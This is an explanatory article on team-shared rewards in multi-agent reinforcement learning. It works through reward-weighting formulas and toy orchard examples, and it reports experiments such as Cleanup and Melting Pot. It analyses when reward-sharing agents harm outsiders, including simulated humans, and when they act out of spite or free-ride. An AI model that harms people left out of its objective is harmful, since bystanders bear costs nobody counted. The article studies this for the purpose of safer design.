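# Team-shared rewards and hostility toward agents outside the welfare sum

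## What a shared team reward is and whom it leaves out

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in one environment, such as a board game, a simulated orchard or a road network. At each step, every agent observes all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. The actions together move the environment to a new state, and each agent receives a number, its reward. An agent's return is the total of its rewards over an episode (one run of the game from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted a little. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule, in practice a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to a high return become more likely. Training usually stops before the policy is put into use, and from then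 on rewards no longer change it, whichever agents it meets.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort environments by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive or zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. Most real situations fall in between, in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In football, for example, a player who only wants the team to win will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player gets a bonus for the goals they score personally, some will shoot when they should have passed. If the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, individual and collective interests conflict directly, and the players are in a social dilemma.

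### Why designers share rewards

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small model of a social dilemma. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) defines it using a cost c of cooperating and a benefit b, where b > c > 0. If both players cooperate, each receives b − c. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator loses c and the defector receives b. If both defect, they receive nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting is better by c, so two self-interested players both defect and end with zero, although each would have received b − c if both had cooperated.

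Learning agents have the same problem. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets the dilemma in a corridor with a goal at each end and a third in the middle. Two agents start on opposite sides of the middle goal, which is the nearest one for both. If both go to it, they collide, and only one of them, chosen at random, gets the reward of 1. Agents that learned only from their own rewards ended up doing this and averaged about 0.5 each, though each could have received close to 1 by going to the goal at its own end.

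Sharing rewards can remove the incentive to defect. Suppose the designer gives each player in the prisoner's dilemma the mean of the two rewards. Two cooperators still get b − c each. If one of them defects, both get (b − c)/2, and if both defect, both get zero. Cooperating now raises a player's reward by (b − c)/2 whatever the partner does. An equal split is more sharing than the problem requires. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) proves that a large enough transfer from every agent always resolves a social dilemma, and gives a method for finding the smallest such transfer. In the game above, if each player keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to its partner, cooperating is the better choice as long as s is below b/(b + c). With b = 5 and c = 1, a player can keep any share below five-sixths and still do better by cooperating.

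The benefit also shows up in richer settings. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had pairs of agents bargain over a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, each agent knowing only what the items were worth to itself. Selfish pairs that could exchange nothing but arbitrary symbols reached 75% of the best possible joint reward; pairs that both received the sum of the two rewards reached 99%. With no communication at all the figures were 77% and 95%, so the better part of the improvement came from the reward and not from the talking. (When agents could exchange both symbols and concrete proposals the gap shrank, to 87% against 92%.)

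A second reason to share rewards, unrelated to selfishness, is that a reward sometimes can't be attributed to a single agent. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), which calls reward sharing a standard paradigm in cooperative multi-agent learning, uses it for two learning agents that jointly steer a debate among other AI agents. One selects which peers a debater attends to, and the other governs the debater's behaviour. Both receive the same reward for the accuracy of the final answer, because the answer depends on how their choices interact. Sharing the reward makes it harder to work out which agent's action caused it, a problem known as credit assignment.

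### One formula, many teams

All these schemes are a single formula with different numbers in it. Let r(j) be the reward that the environment gives to agent j, and let w(i,j) be the weight that the designer puts on that reward when training agent i. Agent i then receives

R(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) · r(j),

where the sum runs over every agent j, including i itself. The right-hand side is agent i's welfare sum. An insider is an agent whose reward has a positive weight in it. An outsider is an agent, or a human, whose reward has a weight of zero or less.

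Selfish training sets w(i,i) to 1 and every other weight to 0. A team reward puts equal weights on the members of i's team and zero on everyone else. Training on the collective return (the sum or mean of the total rewards that all agents in the environment collect in an episode) puts equal weights on every agent. In the bargaining game, which has only two agents, the weights are (1, 0) for a selfish agent and (1, 1) for what Cao and colleagues call a prosocial one. The word "prosocial" is common in this literature and refers to a sum over the agents present during training.

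The formula is older than its use in deep learning. In *Towards Network Games with Social Preferences*, Kuznetsov and Schmid (2010) put the weights in a table with one row per player and called it a social range matrix. (They use costs instead of rewards, but the idea is the same.) A positive entry marks a friend, a zero marks a player whose outcome doesn't matter to the row's player, and a negative entry marks an enemy. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere describes the selfish players of ordinary game theory, and a table of all ones describes complete altruism. The table can also describe coalitions whose members support one another but act "selfishly or maliciously" towards other coalitions. Much of what follows depends on the difference between selfishness, which gives outsiders a weight of zero, and malice, which gives them a negative weight.

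Kuznetsov and Schmid also prove two small results. The first is that multiplying a player's whole row by a positive number does not change the game's equilibria. For a team of fixed size, the incentives are therefore the same whether the designer gives each member the sum of the members' rewards or the mean. The second is that when every weight is 1, the best outcome for the group is always an equilibrium. It need not be the only one, so fully altruistic players can still get stuck in a worse outcome that no player can improve by changing strategy alone.

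Teammates need not share rewards equally. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, distinguishes hard teams, whose members split everything evenly, from soft teams, whose members share but may weight a teammate's reward more or less than their own. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) gives an example of soft sharing among three agents, in which the first receives 0.6 of its own reward plus 0.2 of each of the others'. Baker drew new weights for every episode and set the weights between teams to zero. He noted that weights could also be negative, but he didn't use negative ones.

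The most compact version for populations with several teams is the "credo" of Radke and colleagues. It has only three numbers, which add up to 1: ψ for the agent itself, φ for its team and ω for the whole system. Agent i receives

R(i) = ψ · (its own reward) + φ · (the mean reward of its team) + ω · (the mean reward of all agents).

Take six agents in three teams of two, the arrangement that Radke and colleagues used in Cleanup, a game in which somebody has to clean a river before apples will grow for anybody. An apple is worth one point and cleaning is worth nothing. Suppose that in one episode the members of team A collect 0 and 10 apples (the first spent the episode cleaning), those of team B collect 10 and 10, and those of team C collect 0 and 6. Team A's mean is 5 and the mean of all six is 6. With a credo of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), team A's cleaner receives 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.2.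 Multiplying out the means shows what weight each agent's apples carry in the cleaner's pay:

| Training | Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Weight on own reward | Weight on teammate's reward | Weight on each of the other four | Cleaner's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team reward | (0, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 8/15 | 1/3 | 1/30 | 4.2 |
| Collective return | (0, 0, 1) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 6 |

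In the mixed case all six agents are, strictly speaking, insiders, since a weight of 1/30 is more than zero. But the weight is so small that if an action gained the cleaner one apple and the other teams lost fifteen between them, the cleaner's reward would still rise. Under a pure team reward the other teams have no weight, so teams B and C could lose every apple without changing the cleaner's reward. This is also true in the selfish row, so a team reward takes no weight away from the other teams compared with selfish training.

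### Unfamiliar, uncounted, opposed

Designers mostly leave someone out of the sum for mundane reasons. Yi and colleagues let agents share only with their neighbours in a network, because more distant agents affect one another only indirectly and communication is limited. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), an agent receives its own reward plus a weighted sum of the rewards of its preferred kind of neighbour, and nothing for the rest. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* points out that owners of agents may not want to reveal their reward functions. Radke and colleagues doubt that purely prosocial agents are possible where different manufacturers build the agents or where humans take part. A human bystander sends out no reward signal to add to the sum, so that person's interests have zero weight unless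 the designer includes some stand-in for them.

Being left out of the welfare sum, being a stranger and being an enemy are different things, though they are easy to confuse. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) gives an example that helps to separate them. A self-driving car manufacturer has to train its fleet without knowing whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars must also cope with individuals they never met in training, "who may well be human".

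Suppose the manufacturer trains the fleet in simulated traffic with human drivers, using the mean progress of its own cars as the team reward. The cars meet thousands of these drivers in training, so the drivers are familiar, but they are uncounted because their delays don't lower the fleet's reward. If the manufacturer later puts a car with a newer policy on the road, the older cars find it unfamiliar, even though the reward already counted cars like it. If the manufacturer also rewards the fleet for arriving ahead of a rival firm's cars, those cars become opponents with negative weight, and every minute they lose is a gain for the fleet. Familiarity is therefore independent of being counted, since it depends on who was present in training, while being counted depends on what the designer wrote into the reward.

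Agents can be trained to work against another team even if the designer's code never subtracts that team's reward. In a zero-sum game between two teams, the designer typically gives each agent only its own team's reward, and the rules of the game make the other team's reward the negative of it. An agent can then raise its own team's reward only by lowering the other team's, so the other team is an opponent. Training agents on the collective return is no use in such a game because, as Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) observe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the sum of all players' rewards is always zero.

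The prisoner's dilemma shows how placing zero weight on another player's reward differs from placing negative weight on it. Cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by c and raises the other player's by b. If the agent gives its own reward weight 1 and the other player's weight w, cooperating changes its weighted total by wb − c. At w = 0 the total falls by c, whatever the size of b. At w = −1 it falls by b + c. The agent defects in both cases, so an observer can't tell from its moves alone which weight it has. The two agents behave differently when harming the other player brings no gain of its own. An agent with zero weight then has no reason to do harm, whereas an agent with negative weight will give up some of its own reward to do it.

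Hostility here means behaviour that lowers an outsider's reward, whether or not it also benefits the team. A negative weight on others' rewards does not guarantee a worse result for everyone. Kuznetsov and Schmid cite work on certain network games in which players who profit from others' losses raise overall welfare.

Unfamiliarity needs separate treatment because agents usually train in self-play, against or alongside copies or past versions of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do. An agent may therefore finish training without ever meeting a policy from elsewhere. Baker gives this as a reason against training agents that only ever cooperate. If agents see only cooperation in training, nobody can guarantee what they will do when they first meet a defector.

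Melting Pot is a suite of tests for how trained agents behave among unfamiliar players. A population of agents trains in an environment, learning stops, and some of those agents are then placed with "background" players they have never met. The main score is the mean return of the agents under test, excluding the background players. That exclusion is a feature of the score, not of the training. An agent trained on the collective return had every player's return in its welfare sum, so at test time the background players fill positions that counted during training. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background players' returns, to detect when the tested agents harm them as a side effect without lowering their own returns.

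The question is whether sharing reward within a group makes its members harm outsiders, and if so, how. Harming outsiders may directly increase the team's reward because they are opponents. Harm may also be a by-product of gains the team makes at the expense of agents whose rewards it doesn't count. Sharing can increase this kind of harm, since each agent is then rewarded for its teammates' gains as well as its own. A policy learned against opponents may treat a harmless stranger as an opponent. Or the agents may have no incentive to do harm, but lower strangers' rewards because they are bad at dealing with them.

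These routes are hard to tell apart in the existing research, partly because researchers have mostly studied teams competing against other teams, as Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) note in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*. In a zero-sum game, the rules reward a team for attacking its opponents, and a selfish player would attack too. To attribute the harm to reward sharing, an experimenter has to put selfish agents and reward-sharing agents into the same world, with the same outsiders, and compare what happens to the outsiders.

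## What theory predicts for an agent left out of the sum

Suppose four teammates share an orchard with a fifth agent outside the team. One teammate can drive the fifth agent away from the best trees, but the chase takes time in which the attacker could have picked 5 apples. Afterwards each team member, including the attacker, picks 2 more apples than before, and the fifth agent picks 12 fewer. Whether the attack raises the attacker's reward depends on whose apples that reward counts.

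In general, let an attack cost the attacker c, bring g to each of the team's n members and cost the outsider h. If the attacker's reward gives every team member a weight of 1 and the outsider a weight of w, an agent that maximises this reward attacks when

n·g − c − w·h > 0.

In the orchard, n = 4, g = 2, c = 5 and h = 12. A selfish agent counts only its own 2 extra apples, so an attack changes its reward by 2 − 5 = −3 and it abstains. A team-rewarded agent counts the extra apples of all four members, so an attack changes its reward by 8 − 5 = 3 and it attacks. If the reward also counts the fifth agent fully, the change is 8 − 5 − 12 = −9 and the agent abstains again. The agent breaks even when the fifth agent's weight in the reward is 0.25, since 8 − 5 − 0.25 × 12 = 0.

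The selfish agent doesn't chase the fifth agent away because the benefits would go mostly to others, not because it cares about the outsider. It leaves the river dirty in Cleanup for the same reason. Cleaning fits the same inequality with h = 0, since the cleaner loses c and each teammate gains g. When w = 0, h also drops out of the calculation for an attack, so the two calculations are identical. Sharing reward therefore removes the incentive to free-ride on attacks as well as on helpful work.

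If the team has four members and the attacker loses 5 by attacking, a selfish agent attacks once g exceeds 5, and a team-rewarded agent attacks once g exceeds 1.25. Sharing therefore changes the agent's decision only when g is between 1.25 and 5. Sharing also makes no difference when the attacker alone collects the proceeds. An agent that takes 8 apples from an outsider and loses 5 in the attack comes out 3 ahead under either reward. The prediction applies to attacks that benefit the whole team, such as driving a competitor out of a common orchard.

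Including the outsider in the welfare sum does not guarantee its safety either, because the sum protects it only when its loss would exceed the team's gain. In a team of nine, the team gains 18 − 5 = 13 apples from the attack and the outsider loses 12, so an agent that weighs everyone equally also attacks.

The inequality also assumes that the attacker knows what its attack is worth to the team. Learning agents have to work this out from a reward that combines everyone's results, and some become "lazy agents" that leave work, including attacking, to their teammates.

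### Partial sharing and ill will

Economists have found the same effect in models of conflict between groups. In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (Esteban and Ray, 2011), several groups compete for a budget. Each person decides how much to spend on the fight, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A person maximises (1 − α) times their own payoff plus α times the sum of their group's payoffs, so α = 0 is selfishness and α = 1 is a full team reward. In a group of N people, this multiplies each person's stake in winning by (1 − α) + αN.

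In the orchard example, the multiplier is 1 + 3α. An attack is worthwhile when 2(1 + 3α) exceeds 5, which happens when α is above one half. A designer could have prevented this particular attack by having agents count their teammates' rewards at half weight or less. In Esteban and Ray's model, when the population is large and the cost of fighting rises with the square of spending, quadrupling α roughly doubles the amount that people spend on conflict. Esteban and Ray say α can stand either for altruism or for how well a group's monitoring, promises and threats stop its members from free-riding. The incentive to fight is the same in both cases, so a group can be dangerous even if its members don't care about each other.

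Esteban and Ray's model assumes that the groups are already fighting and predicts only how hard they fight. They note that people who know how damaging a conflict will be may avoid starting it, so the conditions that make fights intense need not make them frequent.

Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, add ill will to a similar contest. Two groups of n players compete, and every member of the winning group receives Q. Each player's utility is its own payoff, plus a times the payoffs of its teammates, minus s times the payoffs of its rivals. When all players have the same a and s, each of them puts in an effort of

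Q · (1 + a(n − 1) + sn) / (4n).

For groups of four and a prize of 16 each, each player spends 1 + 3a + 4s, where a is the weight on each teammate's payoff and s is the weight against each rival's. Selfish players spend 1. Players spend 4 if they count their teammates fully and their rivals not at all, but also if they care nothing for their teammates and give each rival a weight of −0.75. Spending alone therefore can't distinguish the effect of a team reward from spite.

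Because the groups are evenly matched, each wins half the time whatever they spend, so a player's expected payoff is 8 minus its effort. Sharing rewards helps a team against a selfish group, but when both groups share, each player's expected payoff is 4, compared with 7 when all players are selfish. If players count their teammates' payoffs fully and subtract their rivals' payoffs fully, each spends 8, which uses up the whole value of the prize.

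In these models, care for insiders does not bring hatred of outsiders with it. Konrad and Morath ask which pairs of a (the weight on teammates) and s (spite towards outsiders) natural selection would favour. They find that a larger a goes with a smaller s, because either one is enough to raise effort to the favoured level. That level is low. In groups of four without spite, the favoured a is only 1/21, far below the full weight that a team reward gives to teammates. In the best-known model of parochial altruism, by Choi and Bowles, one preference governs sacrifice for the group and an independent one governs hostility to other groups, as *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* explains. Boehm, Fleiss and Rybnicek (2017) found a similar separation in people when they measured social preferences in Austria around the 2016 presidential election. People who were more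 spiteful towards the other camp tended to be less generous to their own.

A team reward gives outsiders zero weight, as selfish training does. If team-rewarded agents harm outsiders more than selfishly trained agents do, the extra harm must either benefit their team or come from something else in training.

### Three routes to harm

The simplest route to harming an outsider is indifference plus a contested resource. The outsider's welfare has zero weight in the sum, and the outsider blocks the team's access to something it can use. The agent harms the outsider when doing so raises the team's reward and otherwise leaves it alone. *Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* proposes a similar account of people, in which they join group conflicts out of concern for their own group and harm the other group as a by-product.

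A negative weight can lead an agent to attack even when its team gains nothing. In the orchard example, if g = 0 and w = −0.5, the total is 0 − 5 + 6 = 1, so the agent attacks. It gives up 5 apples, but half of the outsider's loss adds 6 to its reward. With a weight of zero, the total would be −5 and the agent would not attack.

Besides explicit penalties and zero-sum rules, the way a designer selects agents can produce a negative weight. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions, including spite aimed at one particular group. They point out that if developers keep whichever agent scores highest in its environment, an agent can win by lowering the other scores as well as by raising its own. Selecting between groups on relative performance would favour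 harm to other groups in the same way. This argument is theoretical, and they report no experiment in which training favoured spite.

The remaining route to hostility is a learned habit triggered by a cue. If agents train only in games where every red agent is an opponent, attacking red agents is always rewarded, so training never corrects a policy that relies on colour alone. If the designer then puts the policy into a world where red agents are harmless, it may keep attacking them, even though doing so incurs a penalty of 5 and brings no gain under any reward the designer wrote.

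Group labels can matter even if they never carried any information. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019) gives simulated individuals arbitrary group tags, has them play a prisoner's dilemma, and traces favouritism to their tendency to see members of the other group as all alike. In some earlier models it reviews, individuals know the reputation of each member of their own group but only the overall reputation of the other group. A cooperative outsider therefore cannot earn better treatment than its group gets. The harm in these models is milder than an attack, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma can only withhold help.

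All three routes predict attacks that benefit the team, so observing one does little to distinguish between the routes. Cases where an attack brings the team no benefit are more informative. The table assumes an attack cost of 5, a negative weight of −0.5, and a habit whose cue is always present.

| Situation | Indifference | Negative weight | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team gains 8, outsider loses 12 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
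| Team gains nothing, outsider loses 12 | Abstains | Attacks | Attacks |
| Team gains nothing, outsider loses 8 | Abstains | Abstains | Attacks |
| Team gains nothing, outsider loses 12, training continues | Abstains | Keeps attacking | Attacks die out |

Removing the gain from attacking separates indifference from a negative weight and from a habit. To separate the last two, an experimenter can vary the size of the harm. At a weight of −0.5, giving up 5 to attack is worthwhile only if the outsider loses more than 10, while a habit depends on the cue and not on the damage. This test is not conclusive, because a network trained with a negative weight may have learned a crude habit, especially if all its victims in training lost about the same amount. Continuing to train the agent under the original reward is more reliable. A habitual attack lowers the agent's reward each time, so training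 should weaken the habit as long as the agent sometimes tries holding back. Under a negative weight, each attack raises the reward, so training reinforces it.

Such a test has to exclude gains that arrive later. An agent that gives up 5 apples to cripple a competitor today may collect 20 tomorrow, and an observer who stops watching too early will mistake this for spite. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* argues that people who accept a loss to harm someone else usually believe, rightly or wrongly, that the harm will eventually benefit them or their group. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* addresses a similar problem in biology, where third parties benefit from the victim's loss. Harm that leaves the actor worse off can evolve if the victim is genetically less similar to the actor than the third parties are.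 The victim's relatedness to the actor is then negative, but only relative to those third parties, so indiscriminate spite cannot evolve. The equivalent victim in the orchard is an outsider with a weight of zero whose lost apples all go to teammates.

Justified punishment can also be mistaken for spite. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, and they regard telling the two apart as an unsolved problem. The cleanest test therefore gives an agent the chance to harm an outsider that has done nothing to it, in the last moments of an episode, when nobody on the team can gain from the harm. Laboratory experiments with people come close to this design when they let participants pay to harm another group without helping their own.

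### Why an uncounted agent may still be safe

If the fifth agent picks in another orchard, the team gains nothing by chasing it, and the attacker loses 5. When there is plenty of room, the team will most likely ignore an agent left out of the sum.

An agent left out of the sum also misses out on help, because the team has no reason to give it. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each of 64 learning agents a different string of six binary "genes". An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's, and the partner's was weighted by the share of genes the two had in common. In prisoner's dilemmas, the agents learned to cooperate with partners whose weight exceeded c/b, the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit, and cooperated little with partners below that threshold. This matches Hamilton's rule in biology,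 which says that help for relatives can evolve if its benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds its cost. The experiment supports a break-even weight for help, but its agents had no way to attack and its weights were never negative.

Outsiders are also safer when the team cannot identify them. Radke and colleagues analyse an agent in the prisoner's dilemma that knows how often it meets teammates but not whether its current partner is one. They calculate that the agent gains by cooperating if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), which is one third for b = 5 and c = 1. The reward in their experiments averages the cost of helping an outsider over the whole team, which lowers the threshold to c/b, or one fifth. Above the threshold, the agent helps outsiders it would not help if it could identify them.

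The main protection, however, is what the team would lose in later rounds by attacking. Suppose the fifth agent's trade with the team is worth 1 apple per round to the team as a whole, and an attack would end it permanently. If the team-rewarded agent discounts each later round by a factor of 0.9, the future trade is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9 apples. That is more than the 3 apples gained from a one-off attack, so the agent does not attack. With a discount factor of 0.5, the trade is worth only 1 apple and the agent attacks. The break-even factor is 0.75. Retaliation deters an attack in the same way if the fifth agent can respond by making the team lose more than 3 apples in present value.

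Sharing reward can even strengthen this deterrent. If the gain from an attack rises to 6 apples per member, and the victim cannot catch the attacker but takes 20 apples from one of the attacker's teammates, a selfish attacker still comes out ahead by 6 − 5 = 1. A team-rewarded attacker counts the teammate's loss, gets 24 − 5 − 20 = −1, and abstains. When victims recognise only the attacker's team and retaliate against any member of it, sharing reward makes every member count the loss, whichever member suffers it.

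Repeated play makes peace possible but not certain. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), who proposed reward transfers partly as an alternative to relying on punishment, describe the difficulties. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in it, and therefore nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. If play has no known end, the folk theorem of game theory implies that many patterns of behaviour become equilibria, including bad ones. Players may also fail to notice that somebody has cheated, and selfish players can use punishment against cooperators. To punish an attack, an outsider must also survive it, recognise who was responsible and have the means to respond.

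For learning agents, all of this has to happen during training. If the outsiders in training never retaliate, the agent has no chance to learn that others might. Macé and colleagues describe a different danger, which can stay hidden when training does settle into peace. Agents may keep the peace because each would answer any offence with unending punishment. As long as nobody offends, the punishment never happens, so training doesn't moderate it.

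In one experiment, learning agents treated outsiders better than the one-shot calculation predicts. Radke and colleagues divided 30 agents into five teams of six and paired them at random for prisoner's dilemmas over a million episodes. Each agent could see its partner's team but not the partner's identity. Defecting on an outsider always saved the team the cost of 1, however much cooperating would have benefited the outsider. With a benefit of 2, the agents learned to cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else, as predicted. With a benefit of 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders too. Radke and colleagues compare this to reciprocity between human groups, but did not isolate the cause.

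## Free-riding and credit inside the team

A team reward mixes the effects of an agent's own actions with those of everyone else's, so a team can do badly even when none of its members would gain by shirking. This also matters for outsiders, because it gives designers a reason to share rewards among fewer agents.

### How the signal fades

Suppose every member of an orchard team receives the team's total harvest. Each member's harvest varies randomly between episodes, independently of the others', with a standard deviation of 6 apples. One agent tries a new route between the trees that brings in 3 more apples per episode. If it learned from its own harvest alone, it would have to detect a difference of 3 against a standard deviation of 6. In a team of n members, the difference is still 3, but the standard deviation of the total is 6√n, which is 12 for four members and 60 for a hundred.

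For the difference to reach twice its standard error, the agent has to try each route in 32n episodes. That is 32 episodes of each when it works alone, 128 in a team of four and 3,200 in a team of a hundred. Paying the mean instead of the total doesn't help, because it divides the 3 apples and the random variation by the same n. (It also shrinks the reward for the new route to 0.03 apples in a team of a hundred, which slows learning unless the designer rescales it.)

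Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. They compare the distribution of returns after a particular action with the overall distribution in that situation. If the two are the same, the return gives no evidence about whether the action was good. As a team grows, its mean reward settles near the environment's average whatever any one member does, so the information it carries about that member's action goes to zero. The proof concerns the limit, so it doesn't give the size at which a team in a particular game becomes too large.

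They also prove that a few teammates can make learning easier. In their example, visiting a switch gives no reward, and a feeding spot gives one only after somebody has visited the switch. An agent on its own has to discover that the unrewarded visit leads to a reward later. If a teammate is already waiting at the feeding spot, visiting the switch brings a shared reward at once. In a version with two useless places added, a single agent reached 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair reached 66.5%. Larger teams brought diminishing returns, and their members came to value all the available moves nearly alike.

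Teams of two to four also did best in Cleanup and in Neural MMO, a foraging game in which agents need both food and water. A team of six in Cleanup had three cleaners, two of whom covered the same stretch of river. However, these experiments had only one team in the world, so a larger team also meant a more crowded orchard, which may explain part of the drop in reward per agent.

### Lazy agents and strategic free-riders

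One reason some agents become lazy and leave the work to their teammates is that a shared reward can give them only a faint signal about their own contribution. Suppose two agents are each rewarded for their combined harvest. The first happens to learn quickly and brings in 10 apples. When the second tries to pick, it gets 2 apples but blocks the first agent's path and costs it 3, so the total falls to 9. The second agent earns a higher reward by standing still, so training makes it more likely to do that. With practice it might have picked 8 apples without getting in the way, but it stops trying long before then.

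Laziness can develop without any collisions. The simplest learning rules strengthen each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. If one agent idles while the other collects 10 apples, such a rule strengthens idling as though it had produced the apples. Over many episodes the rule should still come to favor the agent's better actions, but this takes longer in larger teams, and meanwhile teammates adapt to a partner that does nothing.

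A lazy agent of this kind would receive more reward if it worked, whereas a strategic free-rider would receive less. Splitting all rewards and effort penalties equally removes strategic free-riding inside a team. It persists when teammates share only part of their rewards. It also persists between teams, because each team would rather leave a common chore to the others.

An experimenter can tell whether an idle agent is free-riding or has failed to learn by replacing its policy with a hard-working one and checking what happens to its own training reward. If the reward rises, the agent failed to learn; if it falls, the agent had a reason to idle. The distinction matters because sharing more of the reward takes away the motive to free-ride but also adds other agents' luck to the learning signal, which can leave more agents idle because they fail to learn.

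### Six agents and a dirty river

The credo experiment in Cleanup shows both problems. Radke and colleagues put six agents in three teams of two and gave them all the same weights for self, team and system. They ran each of 21 combinations of weights with eight random seeds. For four of these combinations, the table shows how much each apple counts in an agent's reward and the mean reward per agent and episode. The roles come from one run per setting, which Radke and colleagues chose as typical.

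| Self, team, system | Weight on own apples | Weight on teammate's | Weight on each of the other four | Mean reward | Typical roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 1/3 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 249.8 | 1 full-time cleaner, 1 part-time, 4 pickers |

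The six agents that shared everything did worst of these four. Two cleaners are enough to keep four pickers supplied, but four agents cleaned and only two picked, at over 700 apples each. The cleaners had little reason to switch because each already received a sixth of every apple. A cleaner that went to the orchard would gain only a sixth of each apple it picked, and nothing if another agent would have eaten that apple anyway.

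Giving each agent's own reward a weight of 0.2 raised the mean by 33%. An apple of its own is then worth a third to an agent, twice as much as before, and an apple taken from under another picker's nose still brings a net gain of 0.2. In the typical run, two more agents took up picking and the four pickers collected about 600 apples each. (This would put the mean at 400, well above 305.5, so the other runs probably did worse.)

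The agents in the trap were not free-riding strategically, since each would have received more under the better division of labour. Radke and colleagues suspect poor credit assignment, which gets harder as more agents share a reward, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes. A self-weight of 0.2 makes the effects of an agent's own picking easier to detect and also gives it a selfish motive to pick, and either could have got the agents out of the trap. The trap might also be one of the bad equilibria that Kuznetsov and Schmid found possible for complete altruists.

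The last row of the table looks more like ordinary free-riding, and more sharing helped there, whereas the first row already had too much. With weights of 0.7 on its own apples and 0.3 on its teammate's, an agent that gives up one apple to clean benefits only if its teammate gains more than 2.3 apples. When the team weight rises to 0.8, this threshold drops to 1.5, a second team supplies a full-time cleaner, and the mean reward rises by 20%.

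An earlier experiment by Radke and colleagues, also with six agents in Cleanup, compared ways of dividing them into teams. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single group of six. The single group usually fell into the four-and-two split. In two of eight runs it reached three and three, but it still earned less than the smaller teams. With three teams of two, one team typically sent both members to the orchard and relied on the other teams to clean. Selfish agents did worst, and in the run the paper shows, five of them depended on one cleaner.

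For a designer who cares only about output, these results favor small sharing groups, as do the weak scores of collective-return agents in Melting Pot. The setup in the third row of the table outperforms the one in the first by 30%, even though it puts zero weight on four of the six agents. In Cleanup, those outsiders still benefit because a clean river grows apples for everyone. Where a team can profit by harming others, small sharing groups would leave more potential victims out of the welfare sum.

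Designers can escape the trap without leaving any agents out. The second row counts everyone and does at least as well as the third. Designers can also change how much reward agents share as training goes on, as OpenAI did with a "team spirit" setting for its agents in the video game Dota 2.

### Giving each agent its own credit

A designer can also keep the large group and work out what each member contributed. The oldest of the standard methods is the difference reward, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. It subtracts from the team's reward what the team would have earned if one agent had taken some default action, such as standing still:

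D(i) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, d)

Here G is the team's reward, a is the list of all members' actions, a₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action, and d is the default action that replaces it.

In a hypothetical team of four that harvests 12 apples, one member cleans, the first picker gathers 7 apples, the second gathers 5, and the fourth member stands idle. If the cleaner had stood still, only 4 apples would have grown for the team to pick. If the first picker had stood still, the second would have picked 2 of the first's apples, for a team total of 7. If the second picker had stood still, the first would have picked 1 more apple, for a team total of 8.

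| Member | Harvest without its work | Shared reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| First picker | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Second picker | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Idle member | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The idle member gets the same shared reward as the cleaner but a difference reward of zero. If it had blocked a path and reduced the harvest by one apple, its difference reward would have been −1. The four difference rewards add up to 17, more than the 12 apples harvested, because most apples needed both a cleaner and a picker, and both get credit for them.

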